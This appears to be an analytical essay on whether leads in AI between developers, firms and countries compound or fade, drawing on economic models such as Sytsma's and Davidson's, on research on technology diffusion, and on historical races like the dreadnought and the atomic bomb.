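Building a leading model gets more expensive each year, while matching an older one gets cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If a leading model costs $1 billion to train today, next year's will cost about $3.1 billion, assuming frontier training compute quadruples again and chips get cheaper at their usual rate. Matching today's model will then cost only about $260 million, so a developer willing to stay a year behind can spend over 90% less on training than the leader.

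The final training run is also a small part of the cost. OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on experiments as on final runs in 2024, by the estimate mentioned above. A follower can skip many of these experiments if the leader's products show which ideas work. This makes it easier to stay close behind the leader, but it also makes the expense of overtaking harder to justify. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, and a newcomer has to compete with them for scarce chips.

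Rising costs seem more likely to reduce the number of leaders than to leave the followers ever further behind. How far the followers fall behind depends on whether they can still see and use what the leaders build.

#### Models that the public can't use

Leading developers have begun to restrict their most capable models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities without human help. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) described how partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were already using the model to find and fix bugs before its public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Mythos may not have found all of them, but the timing suggests that early access was valuable.

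A developer can also release a model but withhold some of its functions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities, according to Axios.

There are good safety reasons to restrict release, since the same model could help criminals find bugs before anyone fixes them. But restricting release also prevents outsiders from buying the capability and competitors from training their models on its answers. Open models could then stay four months behind the publicly available models while falling further behind the restricted ones.

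A developer that withholds a model loses the revenue and user data that a release would bring, and a rival with a similar model can take its customers. Close competitors therefore pressure each other to release their models. This pressure would weaken if one of them got far ahead, or if a developer gained more from using a model to do research than from selling it.

### Whether AI favours large firms that use it

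AI could also concentrate industries that use it but don't develop it, such as retail or insurance. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) compare American industries by growth in the share of job adverts listing AI skills. From 2010 to 2018, the biggest firm's share of sales rose by 8 percentage points more in industries where this growth was one standard deviation larger. From 2019 to 2025, there was essentially no relationship between the two.

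In their explanation, large firms adopt AI first because they can spread the fixed cost of adoption over more sales, and they gain customers as a result. As AI gets cheaper, large firms use more of it, which raises concentration, but smaller firms also begin to adopt it, which lowers concentration. In their model, the second effect outweighs the first once about 15% of firms have adopted AI. They estimate American adoption at about 18%, so they expect concentration to fall.

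This is an early draft, and I would not rely heavily on the turning point, which comes from the model rather than from observation.

The data also cover only publicly listed companies, and a small firm that subscribes to a chatbot doesn't advertise for AI skills. In both periods, markups (prices relative to costs) rose faster in industries that adopted more AI. Customers may therefore pay more even where the largest firm isn't gaining market share.

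Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect more powerful AI to lead instead to larger firms and more concentrated industries. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among many people. If a café's manager knows what the neighbourhood likes to eat and a distant head office doesn't, it is better for the manager to own the café, because an owner has more reason to keep learning about the customers.

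AI could weaken this argument by turning the manager's knowledge into data that head office can store and copy, and by letting head office use data from thousands of cafés at once. Once the knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is more efficient in their model whenever the gain from coordination is large enough relative to what a manager could achieve alone. If a manager working alone could realise a tenth of the value of their extra effort, central direction has to make that effort 1.3 times as valuable for central ownership to be more efficient. If they could realise half, the required multiple is 2.5.

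Both predictions could come true, one after the other. Cheap AI tools may help small firms today, and more capable systems may later remove the advantage of being close to the customer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find the early evidence largely consistent with their view, but much of it concerns older information technology.

### How a short lag could become a large gap

A lag of a few months matters more when AI improves faster, because the gap in capability is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed of progress. At the current pace of 16 ECI points a year, a follower six months behind trails by a modest 8 points. If progress became four times as fast and the follower stayed six months behind, it would trail by 32 points, about the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released three years apart.

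The effect on research could be larger. If each point makes AI research 9% more productive, a developer that is 8 points ahead is twice as productive at research, and one that is 32 points ahead is about 16 times as productive. This extrapolates a rough estimate far beyond the models it came from, but it shows how a constant lag could become an advantage that the follower can no longer overcome by copying.

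The lag might also change. Followers would have AI researchers too, which could shorten the time it takes to copy a discovery. But copying would take longer if the leader stopped releasing its best models, or if each improvement required more chips than followers could get.

An acceleration may also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until another part limits progress. If two necessary parts each use half the compute, cutting one part's use to almost nothing only doubles overall efficiency. The leader would then slow down, and a follower six months behind would reach the same limit six months later. In the meantime, the leader could use its advantage to sign up customers or reserve the next few years' supply of chips, and those contracts would outlast the spurt.

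## A model of economic leads between states

A country can have the best AI models and still grow more slowly than a rival that uses AI more widely or has more hardware to run it on. Comparing states therefore requires a model of whole economies, in which technology, adoption and income affect one another. Sytsma built one to find out when a lead becomes what he calls a decisive economic advantage, meaning a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can't recover.

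His term adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that an actor has such an advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom's term describes a position an actor has already reached, whereas Sytsma's describes how a lead grows. A country could have a decisive economic advantage while only slightly richer than its rival, provided the lead is self-reinforcing. It could also become a hundred times as rich as a nuclear-armed rival and still be unable to conquer it.

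### How three gaps feed one another

The model has a leading bloc and a following bloc, each of which could be one country or several. Sytsma assumes that AI can do any work that people can, so a bloc can keep adding workers by running more AI. He tracks three gaps, each measured as the logarithm of a ratio:

- The technology gap, x, is how much more the leader gets out of each worker or AI system.
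- The deployment gap, z, is how much more AI labour the leader puts to work.
- The hardware gap, h, is how much more AI the leader has the machines to run.

If investment follows productivity quickly and capital costs the same in both blocs, the income gap, y, equals x + z. These gaps are logarithms, so adding them multiplies the underlying ratios. A leader with 1.5 times the technology and twice the deployment therefore has three times the income.

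Each gap then changes according to its own equation:

yearly change in x = λ<sub>x</sub>x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

yearly change in z = λ<sub>z</sub>z + ρx − τ × (z − h, if z is larger)

yearly change in h = λ<sub>h</sub>h + μy

| Coefficient | What it measures | Range Sytsma considers |
|---|---|---|
| λ<sub>x</sub> | How the technology gap affects its own growth: negative if copying wins, positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than copying helps the follower | −0.30 to 0.50 |
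| λ<sub>z</sub> | How fast the deployment gap fades as the follower adopts AI too | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ<sub>h</sub> | How fast the hardware gap fades as the follower builds its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's technology gains from wider use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
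| μ | How much a higher income speeds up hardware building | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The leader also begins with a head start, during which each equation has an extra positive constant. For example, a constant of 0.5 in the first equation would make the leader's technology about 65% better than the follower's after a year. After the head start fades, the coefficients determine what happens to the lead.

### When the lead grows

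Suppose first that both blocs have all the hardware they need. Only x and z then matter, and in the long run they grow or shrink together at some common rate r. Write a for the rate at which the technology gap fades by itself (−λ<sub>x</sub>) and b for the same rate for deployment (−λ<sub>z</sub>). The first two equations become:

rx = −ax + βz

rz = ρx − bz

Solving each for z/x and setting the results equal gives:

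(r + a)(r + b) = βρ

The left side equals ab when r is zero and rises with r. If both gaps fade by themselves, r can therefore be positive only if βρ is greater than ab. So the lead compounds if the product of the two cross-feedbacks exceeds the product of the two rates of fading.

Suppose both gaps fade at a rate of 0.2 a year. If the cross-feedbacks are 0.1 each, r is −0.1 and the log gap halves about every seven years, so a leader twice as rich as the follower is 1.4 times as rich after seven years. If they are 0.9 each, r is 0.7 and the log gap doubles about once a year. A twofold income lead then becomes about fourfold after one year, 17-fold after two and 290-fold after three. At the threshold of 0.2 each, the lead stays constant.

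A lead can fade even when one link is strong. If β is 0.9 but better technology barely widens use, with ρ at 0.04, the product is 0.036, just under the threshold of 0.04. The lead then fades, but takes 67 years to halve.

If the technology gap reinforces itself, a is negative and the equation always has a positive solution. The lead then grows no matter how weak the other links are.

#### When hardware runs short

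No country could build hardware fast enough for a 290-fold lead in three years. Once the leader wants to run more AI than its machines allow, its technology improves only with the AI it can actually run, so h replaces z in the first equation. The lead can still grow through a slower loop, in which income pays for hardware, hardware allows more use, and use improves the technology that raises income. With c for the rate at which the hardware gap fades, and μ smaller than c, the lead grows if:

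βμ > a(c − μ)

In the strong case above, where a and c are both 0.2 and β is 0.9, the log gap doubles every four and a half years instead of every year if μ is 0.1, the top of Sytsma's range. If μ is below about 0.036, the lead fades. A hardware shortage can therefore slow a lead's growth, stop it, or protect the lead, depending on how much of its extra income the leader puts into machines.

Sytsma ties the range of μ to AI infrastructure spending of 0.3% to 10% of a bloc's output, where the upper end is comparable to a wartime mobilisation. Understanding AI reported that five American companies invested $230 billion in one quarter of 2026, which is about 3% of American output at a yearly rate. Taken literally, that is just under the threshold in this example. But the match between spending and μ is loose and β is a guess, so a modest error in either could put the economy above the threshold.

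Slow investment outside AI makes less difference. When hardware is plentiful, it delays the effect of better technology on income but can't make a growing lead shrink.

### What happened in 4,000 simulated races

Nobody knows most of these coefficients, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from their ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and let investment respond either quickly or slowly, which makes eight cases.

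In every case, 20% to 24% of runs converged. The share in which the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as its rival within 20 years ranged from 39%, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62%, with a two-year head start and fast investment. To get that far ahead from a level start, a bloc has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than its rival. A longer head start hardly changed how often the lead grew, but it did change how large the lead became in 20 years.

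The technology gap reinforced itself in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold income gap. These runs took about ten years on average to get there, and the other 82 took longer. All but two of those 82 depended on the hardware loop. Sytsma suggests that feedback between use and technology could plausibly start a divergence, but that a leader on this path typically runs short of hardware, after which reinvested income does most to widen the gap.

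Sytsma then reran the simulations that had ended in a hundredfold gap, but let the follower act when the leader was five times as rich. Under denial, the follower restricts the leader's chips and supplies and slows its research. Under containment, it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented the hundredfold gap.

| Policy | Technology gap reinforces itself | Technology gap fades by itself |
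|---|---|---|
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When medium denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by about one year if technology reinforced itself and by about five years if it didn't. Acting earlier helped, but even at the earliest point Sytsma tested, strong denial prevented the gap in only about a quarter of the cases where technology reinforced itself.

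The size of the policies explains much of this contrast. Medium denial lowers λ<sub>x</sub> by 0.04, but λ<sub>x</sub> can be as high as 0.50, so it usually stays positive and the lead keeps growing. A small cut can't cancel a large feedback, but whether a follower could make a larger cut remains open. The right-hand column is also based on only about 80 runs.

A more practical difficulty is that the follower would need something the leader can't do without. At present, the leading country is the one restricting chip exports to its rival.

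### Why the frequencies mean little

The headline shares depend mainly on the range chosen for λ<sub>x</sub>. Sytsma draws it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in five eighths of runs, all of which diverge by construction. With an upper limit of 0.10, it would be positive in only a quarter of runs.

Sytsma gets the upper limit from a calculation about automated AI research. AI software now improves by about 1.4 log points a year, and automation might quadruple that pace for the leader, adding three times the current rate. If half of this added progress matters for the wider economy and a quarter of the gain is unavailable to the follower, the leader's edge is 1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.53 log points a year. Sytsma chose the 0.25 for simplicity, and halving it would halve the limit.

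The calculation also measures a steady edge in growth rather than λ<sub>x</sub>. A steady edge widens the log gap by the same amount each year, however large the lead already is. An edge of 0.53 would still be dangerous, since it would produce a hundredfold technology gap in nine years, but the lead wouldn't compound. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate that AI research doesn't yet sustain its own acceleration also gives little support for a strongly positive λ<sub>x</sub> today.

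The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. Sytsma lets both run from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence to narrow them. Their product averages 0.25, while the product of the two fading rates averages about 0.03 in draws where technology fades. With unlimited hardware, about six in seven of those draws would therefore diverge. Fewer than half did in the simulation, presumably because hardware shortages held many leaders back.

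Divergence in the model can also be very mild. Among the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. These runs count as decisive economic advantages because their gaps are self-reinforcing, but few people would call a 30% difference in income decisive.

At the other extreme, the largest gaps depend on the coefficients staying constant, but in reality a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. Suppose the log gap grows by 10% a year when it is tiny, and faster catching up lowers that growth rate by five percentage points for each additional unit of log gap. The gap then stops growing at 2, which is a leader-to-follower ratio of 7.4. Sytsma acknowledges that this kind of catching up would produce a large but finite gap instead of endless divergence.

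The model also leaves out third countries, alliances and changes in institutions, although whether other states can combine against a leader depends on politics as much as growth. Sytsma cautions that the model tracks income, not military or geopolitical power. He also assumes that AI systems stay under their operators' control.

The conditions are much more reliable than the frequencies because they don't depend on how often a particular number is drawn. They show that a lead can compound even if technology spreads quickly, as long as the feedback from use and reinvestment is strong enough. They also show what to measure, especially how much developers learn from wider use and how much additional income goes into hardware.

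### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

Sytsma's leader has one rival, whereas Tom Davidson, in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), asks whether a country could outgrow all its rivals combined. Hadshar called the simplest form of this scenario naive. Davidson describes his conclusions as tentative.

Davidson assumes that once AI and robots can do all work, an economy can turn output into more workers, which produce more output. In his formula, the growth rate then rises in proportion to output, so an economy that is 50% larger grows 50% faster.

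Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and grows by 6% a year, while everyone else together has 40% and grows by 4%. On this formula, the rest of the world follows exactly the same path as the leader, about eight years behind. The formula also reaches infinite output after 17 years, so growth must level off at some point. The leader's final share depends on how fast growth is by then and how far behind the others are:

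| Output eventually doubles every | Leader's share if the rest are 8 years behind | Leader's share if they are 1 year behind |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 76% | 53% |
| 2 years | 95% | 59% |
| 1 year | 99.7% | 67% |
| 1 month | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Davidson thinks output could eventually double within weeks, but he notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader needs more than half of world output at the start, because countries that trade with each other grow like a single larger economy. The United States has about a quarter, so the other countries would outgrow it if they formed a bloc. But the lead in AI might raise the American share. Davidson points to Britain, whose share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose from 1:3 to 8:3, the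 United States would have 73% of world output. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

Trade creates a second difficulty, since no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for instance, depend on suppliers in several countries. Davidson replies that the leader could separate its economy gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms. Even if a sudden break cut every country's output by two thirds, their shares of world output would stay the same, and fast growth would soon make up the loss.

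Davidson finds the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make from scratch, train their own models on the answers of models they rent, and take apart any robot they can buy. In the table, copying moves the rest of the world from the first column of shares towards the second. To prevent this, the leader's government would have to block profitable sales that its own companies would compete to make. He thinks such an effort is most likely if a small group seizes power, or if the United States and its allies extend their chip controls to keep advanced AI from authoritarian countries.

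A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected leaks to stop once AI systems replaced human researchers, because there would be no people left to bribe or hire away. That would leave fewer ways to steal a discovery, but followers could still learn from what the leader sells.

#### Space, and a single company

A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet, such as the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the energy in the solar system, it would keep that share after others had caught up in technology. Davidson is unsure whether the country could claim a larger share of the energy than its share of output, which would widen its lead.

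He also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. If it had $1 trillion of physical capital that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion that he estimates for everyone else. He would bet against this happening soon after AI reaches human level, when he expects capital to double about once a year. At that pace, overtaking everyone else would take nine years, and the company would have to hold off competitors and governments throughout. In a later note, he calls the scenario more plausible if AI research has already accelerated greatly by then.

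### Whether automation ends catch-up growth

Poor countries have often grown faster than rich ones by using foreign technology and cheap labour to make goods for export. South Korea and much of East Asia started this way and then moved to more complex products. Automation could prevent other poor countries from doing the same, since a company that can run a factory with robots has less reason to build it where wages are low.

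*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) shows how a country could lose even as the world gets richer. In its simplest model, world output is K<sup>α</sup>L<sup>1−α</sup>, where K is capital and L is labour. Workers receive a share 1 − α of the total. A poor country owns only labour. Automation raises α, and companies adopt it whenever K/L is above 1, in suitably chosen units.

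Say that automation raises α from 0.33 to 0.43:

- If K/L is 2, world output rises by 7%, but the poor country's income falls by 9%.
- If K/L is 10, world output rises by 26% and the poor country's income rises by 7%.

In both cases the country gets a smaller share of world income. It becomes poorer in absolute terms only if capital is so scarce that growth in output doesn't make up for the smaller share.

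The loss may also be temporary. Higher returns lead people to accumulate more capital, which raises wages. In the two-factor model, workers always gain in the long run if the return that savers require stays the same. This may not hold if land or another natural resource is scarce, because its owners may take the gains. AI could also hurt poor countries that export natural resources instead of labour, by helping industry use less of those resources.

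Korinek and Stiglitz also expect AI to be harder to copy than earlier technology, because private companies do much of the research and keep the results to themselves, and because access to data is concentrated. They warn that convergence between poor and rich countries could be "arrested, perhaps even reversed", which is weaker than the claim that automation will end catch-up growth. They expect some countries, such as China, to have developed far enough to gain from AI, and see room for others to grow through services and agriculture.

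### What spreads and what stays behind

The evidence on knowledge seems to favour followers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, China produced more than 35% of the research in leading journals in 2022, more than the United States or the European Union, and received nearly 70% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024–2025. The patent figure is weaker evidence because patents vary enormously in value. *Sovereignty by Download*, from the Canadian research centre CIGI, describes how users can adapt Chinese open models to local languages and run them without a giant data centre.

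All this narrows the technology gap but not the hardware gap. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. In Sytsma's terms, the technology gap between them may be small while the hardware gap is large. Under his second condition, the hardware gap can reopen the technology gap if developers learn enough from wider use. Followers are therefore safest if they can copy what the leader learns from use as well as the models it has already released.

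Davidson gives another reason to expect hardware and machinery to spread. AI that can plan and design still needs factories, workers and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. An American company could earn more by having its AI tell German workers how to build robots in German factories than by waiting for new factories at home. The first advanced robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next ones.

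Who profits would depend on competition between suppliers. If several American companies offered similar AI, the German manufacturer could use the competition to negotiate a lower price and keep most of the gain. A monopolist could charge a fee equal to nearly all of the gain. German output would rise in both cases, but under a monopoly much of the income would go to Americans.

#### Paying for AI from abroad

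*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates those fees in a country based on Britain that imports its AI. The foreign owner collects about an eighth of the country's output each year as a licence fee and uses its savings to buy shares in local companies. If the country's capital is worth three times its yearly output, an owner who reinvests the whole fee can buy about 4% of that capital in the first year. In the simulation, foreign ownership gradually rises to about 70% of the capital stock, and it approaches 100% if the fee grows to between a quarter and half of output.

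These figures come from one author's simulation, and they depend on AI suppliers keeping enough market power to charge such fees. Competition from cheap open models would lower the fee and slow the transfer of ownership. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, since a country that sends much of its income abroad each year has less left to buy its own companies.

An importing country also finds this income hard to tax. In Wossnig's model, taxes on company profits, robots and computing mostly don't apply to the fee, and a wealth tax on residents doesn't cover an owner who lives elsewhere. The country can tax the fee by taxing AI sales made there or the payment as it leaves. With a fee of 12.5% of output, a 20% tax on the payment would raise 2.5% of output, unless the supplier raised its price in response.

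A supplier might also refuse to sell. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that weaker states could lose access to data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. An importer that runs an open model on its own hardware can tax foreign suppliers with less fear of losing access. One that rents both the model and the chips has to weigh the tax revenue against the risk of losing a service its companies depend on.

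## How long leads between rivals have lasted

Followers have usually caught up in the past. Sytsma describes one side of the AI debate as expecting them to do so again and being unsure only how fast. Past leads give some idea of the speed, but estimates depend heavily on what counts as catching up, because a country can build its first copy of a machine decades before it uses the machine as widely as the leader does.

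### From the leader's first to the follower's first

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists the years in which countries first acquired several strategic technologies. The table gives more exact dates for three of these races and adds three leads that Britain held.

| Lead | Began | Ended | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-powered cotton spinning, Britain over the United States | 1771 | 1790 | 19 years | A British mill worker emigrated and rebuilt the machines from memory |
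| British industry as a whole | About 1780 | About 1900 | About 120 years | The United States adopted and improved British methods, then overtook Britain in income per person |
| Dreadnought battleship, Britain over Germany | December 1906 | October 1909 | 2 years 10 months | Germany built its own |
| Atomic bomb, United States over the Soviet Union | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | Soviet research, with help from spies |
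| Hydrogen bomb, United States over the Soviet Union | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years | Soviet research |
| Satellite, Soviet Union over the United States | October 1957 | January 1958 | 4 months | The United States already had rockets and a satellite programme |

Bostrom's dates are correct, but listing only the year can be misleading. The lead in the satellite race looks like a year in his list (1957 and 1958) but lasted only four months.

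The American lead on the hydrogen bomb is harder to measure because it depends on the definition. The United States tested its device in 1952. Bostrom gives 1953 for the Soviet Union, when it tested a single-stage bomb that used some fusion, which makes the lead nine months. If only the two-stage design counts, which allows much larger explosions, the lead was three years, because the Soviet Union did not have one until 1955. But the American device weighed more than 70 tonnes, too much for any aircraft to carry, and the Soviet Union dropped a two-stage bomb from a plane six months before the United States did.

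A rival that builds its first copy of a new weapon also closes only part of the gap in numbers. Germany had its first dreadnought within three years of Britain's, but it never had as many as Britain. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* describes how Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the British navy, shocked his colleagues in 1909 by warning that Britain might have only 16 modern battleships to Germany's 13 by 1911. Britain then built more ships and still had the larger fleet when war began in 1914. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 but didn't have as many nuclear weapons as the United States until the late 1970s, according to estimates by the nuclear analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen.

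### From a first copy to equal use

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn provide the best evidence on ordinary technologies. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), they studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. They estimated the adoption dates from the shape of each country's growth in use, because a technology spreads fastest soon after it arrives.

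The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has become much shorter. In a 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn reported that steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in their data, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented a decade later. Lags began to shrink long before digital technology or post-war globalisation.

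These figures count from the date of invention, so they don't measure any country's lead over another. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extend the work to 31 technologies and find an average adoption lag of 37 years for electric cars, counting from a 1973 General Motors prototype. The lag hardly varies between countries, so for most of that time every country was waiting for better batteries and none was far ahead. The gaps between countries were much larger for steamships. Comin and Hobijn estimate that the United States adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959, 146 years after the United States.

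Fink and colleagues estimate that even after adopting a technology, developing countries use it about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. The figure is 28% for telephones, 50% for personal computers and 44% for the internet. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, show that over the past two centuries poor countries have come to adopt new technologies sooner after rich ones do, but have fallen further behind in how much they use them.

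Fink and colleagues think digital technology may be reversing this. They find that developing countries use 4G mobile networks 35% more intensively than advanced economies. But their mobile network data count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so the finding is evidence of coverage and only little evidence of use. The internet and personal computers, which they measure more directly, show the old pattern.

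Followers tend to close the gap in any single technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito estimate in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the average speed of convergence is 4% a year, and that convergence is three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. At 4% a year, half of the gap remains after 17 years. If an important new technology arrives before then, a follower can be catching up in every technology it has and still be behind overall.

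#### Why wide use can matter more than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that how widely countries use general-purpose technologies decides which one becomes the leading economy. These technologies, such as electricity, improve over time and are useful in most industries. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he says that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands because iron machinery spread gradually through its whole economy, and that the famous cotton mills mattered less.

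Ding's other cases follow the same pattern. Germany had many of the best chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States applied machine tools and basic chemical processes across more industries. Japan led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American companies put computers to wider use. In each case, the winner had more ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to a particular factory or office. He expects the United States to do better than China with AI for the same reason.

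If Ding is right, a lead of a few months in the best AI model matters less to a country than how many of its hospitals, factories and offices use AI well. But his theory explains the past much better than it predicts the future. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a review roundtable by Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), includes the objections that the theory offers no way to recognise a general-purpose technology in advance and largely ignores politics. Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is a special case, because a technology that replaces workers might drive its own spread. The countries that came out ahead in Ding's cases had to train engineers over decades. A country with enough computing hardware might instead be able to run AI engineers, and the advantage would then go to whoever owned the hardware.

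### Whether copying has become harder

Shorter adoption lags suggest that leads are getting shorter, but buying a technology is much easier than learning to make it. A country can have mobile phones within a few years of their invention and still be unable to produce the chips inside them.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced weapons have become harder to imitate because they are much more complex. Imperial Germany could build a ship to rival the Dreadnought, but China has struggled to build fighter jets as good as American ones, despite reverse engineering and computer espionage. Much of the necessary knowledge is hard to steal because it is tacit, meaning that engineers learn it by doing the work and can't fully write it down.

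The dates fit this argument. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, more than 11 years after the American F-22, while Germany took less than three years to match Britain's Dreadnought. But two cases can't establish a trend, and these differ in more than the weapons' complexity. Germany in 1906 was about as industrialised as Britain, whereas China was still a poor country when the United States designed the F-22. China's longer delay may partly reflect how far behind it started.

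Robert Farley, an expert on military technology, raised other objections in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). The argument may not apply to simpler weapons such as cruise and ballistic missiles. Countries can also buy weapons they can't make. And if technical difficulty were enough to stop copying, governments would not need treaties against the spread of weapons.

Trained AI models are easy to copy, but the most advanced chips are very hard to reproduce. A thief who copies a model has the whole product, while one who steals the plans for a jet engine still has to work out how to build it. Making advanced chips depends on the kind of tacit knowledge that Gilli and Gilli describe, so their argument suggests that a lead in hardware will outlast a lead in models.

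### The divergence after 1800

The main exception to the pattern of short leads is the gap between industrial countries and the rest of the world. In *The World Economy* (2001), the economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that average income in Western Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand and Japan was about twice that of the rest of the world in 1820, and nearly seven times as high in 1998.

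For the ratio to rise from 2 to 7 over 178 years, the leaders had to grow only 0.7 percentage points a year faster than the followers, on average. The gap became large because nothing closed it for so long. This doesn't show that the lead compounded, since a steady edge of 0.7 points would have had the same result.

Comin and Mestieri attribute much of the divergence to technology. They find that late adoption explains a significant part of it in the nineteenth century, and that less intensive use explains it in the twentieth. This does not explain why poor countries adopted machines late and used them little. Comin and Hobijn found that adoption lags alone account for at least a quarter of the income differences between countries, so a large part may have other causes.

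Conquest may have helped some leads last. According to the historian Daniel Headrick, Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. Industrial weapons and steamships made conquest cheaper, and conquest let the leading countries decide what their colonies could do. A colony couldn't protect its new industries with its own tariffs, which the United States and Germany did while they were catching up with Britain. If colonial rule kept colonies from copying the leading countries' technology, then those countries had used their technological lead to gain political control that prolonged it.

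It is unclear how much of the divergence this explains. Ethiopia and Thailand largely escaped colonial rule but still fell far behind, while Japan also escaped it and caught up. Japan's income per person was 42% of the average for today's rich countries in 1870, 56% in 1920, and above the average by 1980. Comin and Hobijn find that once its government began to industrialise after 1867, Japan took up nineteenth-century technologies about as quickly as those countries did.

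Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan later caught up even faster. They had adopted many technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but they took up newer ones about as fast as rich countries. Their incomes grew by around 6% a year from 1960 to 1995, which multiplies income nearly eightfold. So a lead that has lasted more than a century can disappear within a working lifetime, though few countries have closed one that quickly.

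Leads among industrial countries have been much shorter than their leads over everyone else. Britain, Germany and the United States copied one another within years or decades because each had engineers, capital and a government that wanted to catch up. The same could happen with AI, where the leading developers are now only months apart. But that small gap is poor evidence of how quickly countries with few chips and little money to buy more could catch up.

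### Family fortunes

The evidence on families also conflicts. In *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (2015), Arnott, Bernstein and Wu argue that great American fortunes fade quickly. Fewer than a tenth of the names on the first *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans, from 1982, were still on the list in 2014. Taxes, spending, charity, division among heirs and bad investments had reduced many fortunes.

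However, a family can drop off the list without losing its lead. It took about $75 million to get on the list in 1982 and $1.55 billion in 2014. A family that began with $75 million and earned 8% a year after all its spending would have had about $880 million by 2014. It would have dropped off the list even though its fortune had grown faster than total American household wealth. The names also change when people die, even if their children are rich. The list is therefore good evidence that new fortunes overtake old ones, but much weaker evidence that old fortunes shrink towards the average.

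In *Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run*, the economists Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti compared families in a Florentine tax census of 1427 with people who had the same surnames in the city's 2011 tax records. A surname at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 predicts 5% higher earnings in 2011 than one at the 10th percentile. For wealth, the corresponding difference is 12%.

These differences are small, but it is surprising that there are any. By their estimate, about 4% of the original gap in earnings (measured in logarithms) remains after roughly twenty generations. If each generation passed on half of its advantage to the next, only about a millionth would be left. For 4% to remain, each generation must have passed on about 85% of its advantage.

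The method may exaggerate this persistence. It misses families that died out or left Florence, and they may have done worse than those that stayed. Surnames also reflect more than inherited money, since relatives can pass on education, professions and connections. Still, neither Florence nor the *Forbes* list shows leads that compound. The Florentine gap has almost disappeared, though far more slowly than turnover among the richest Americans would suggest. An early advantage in AI wealth could also fade slowly enough to benefit an owner's great-grandchildren.

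### What famous races leave out

The six leads in the table are shorter than average because historians remember cases in which the stakes were high and a strong rival was trying hard to catch up. A list of such races excludes leads that no one contested. For example, the United States landed people on the Moon in 1969 and no other country has done so since, mostly because the Soviet Union gave up and nobody else tried until much later.

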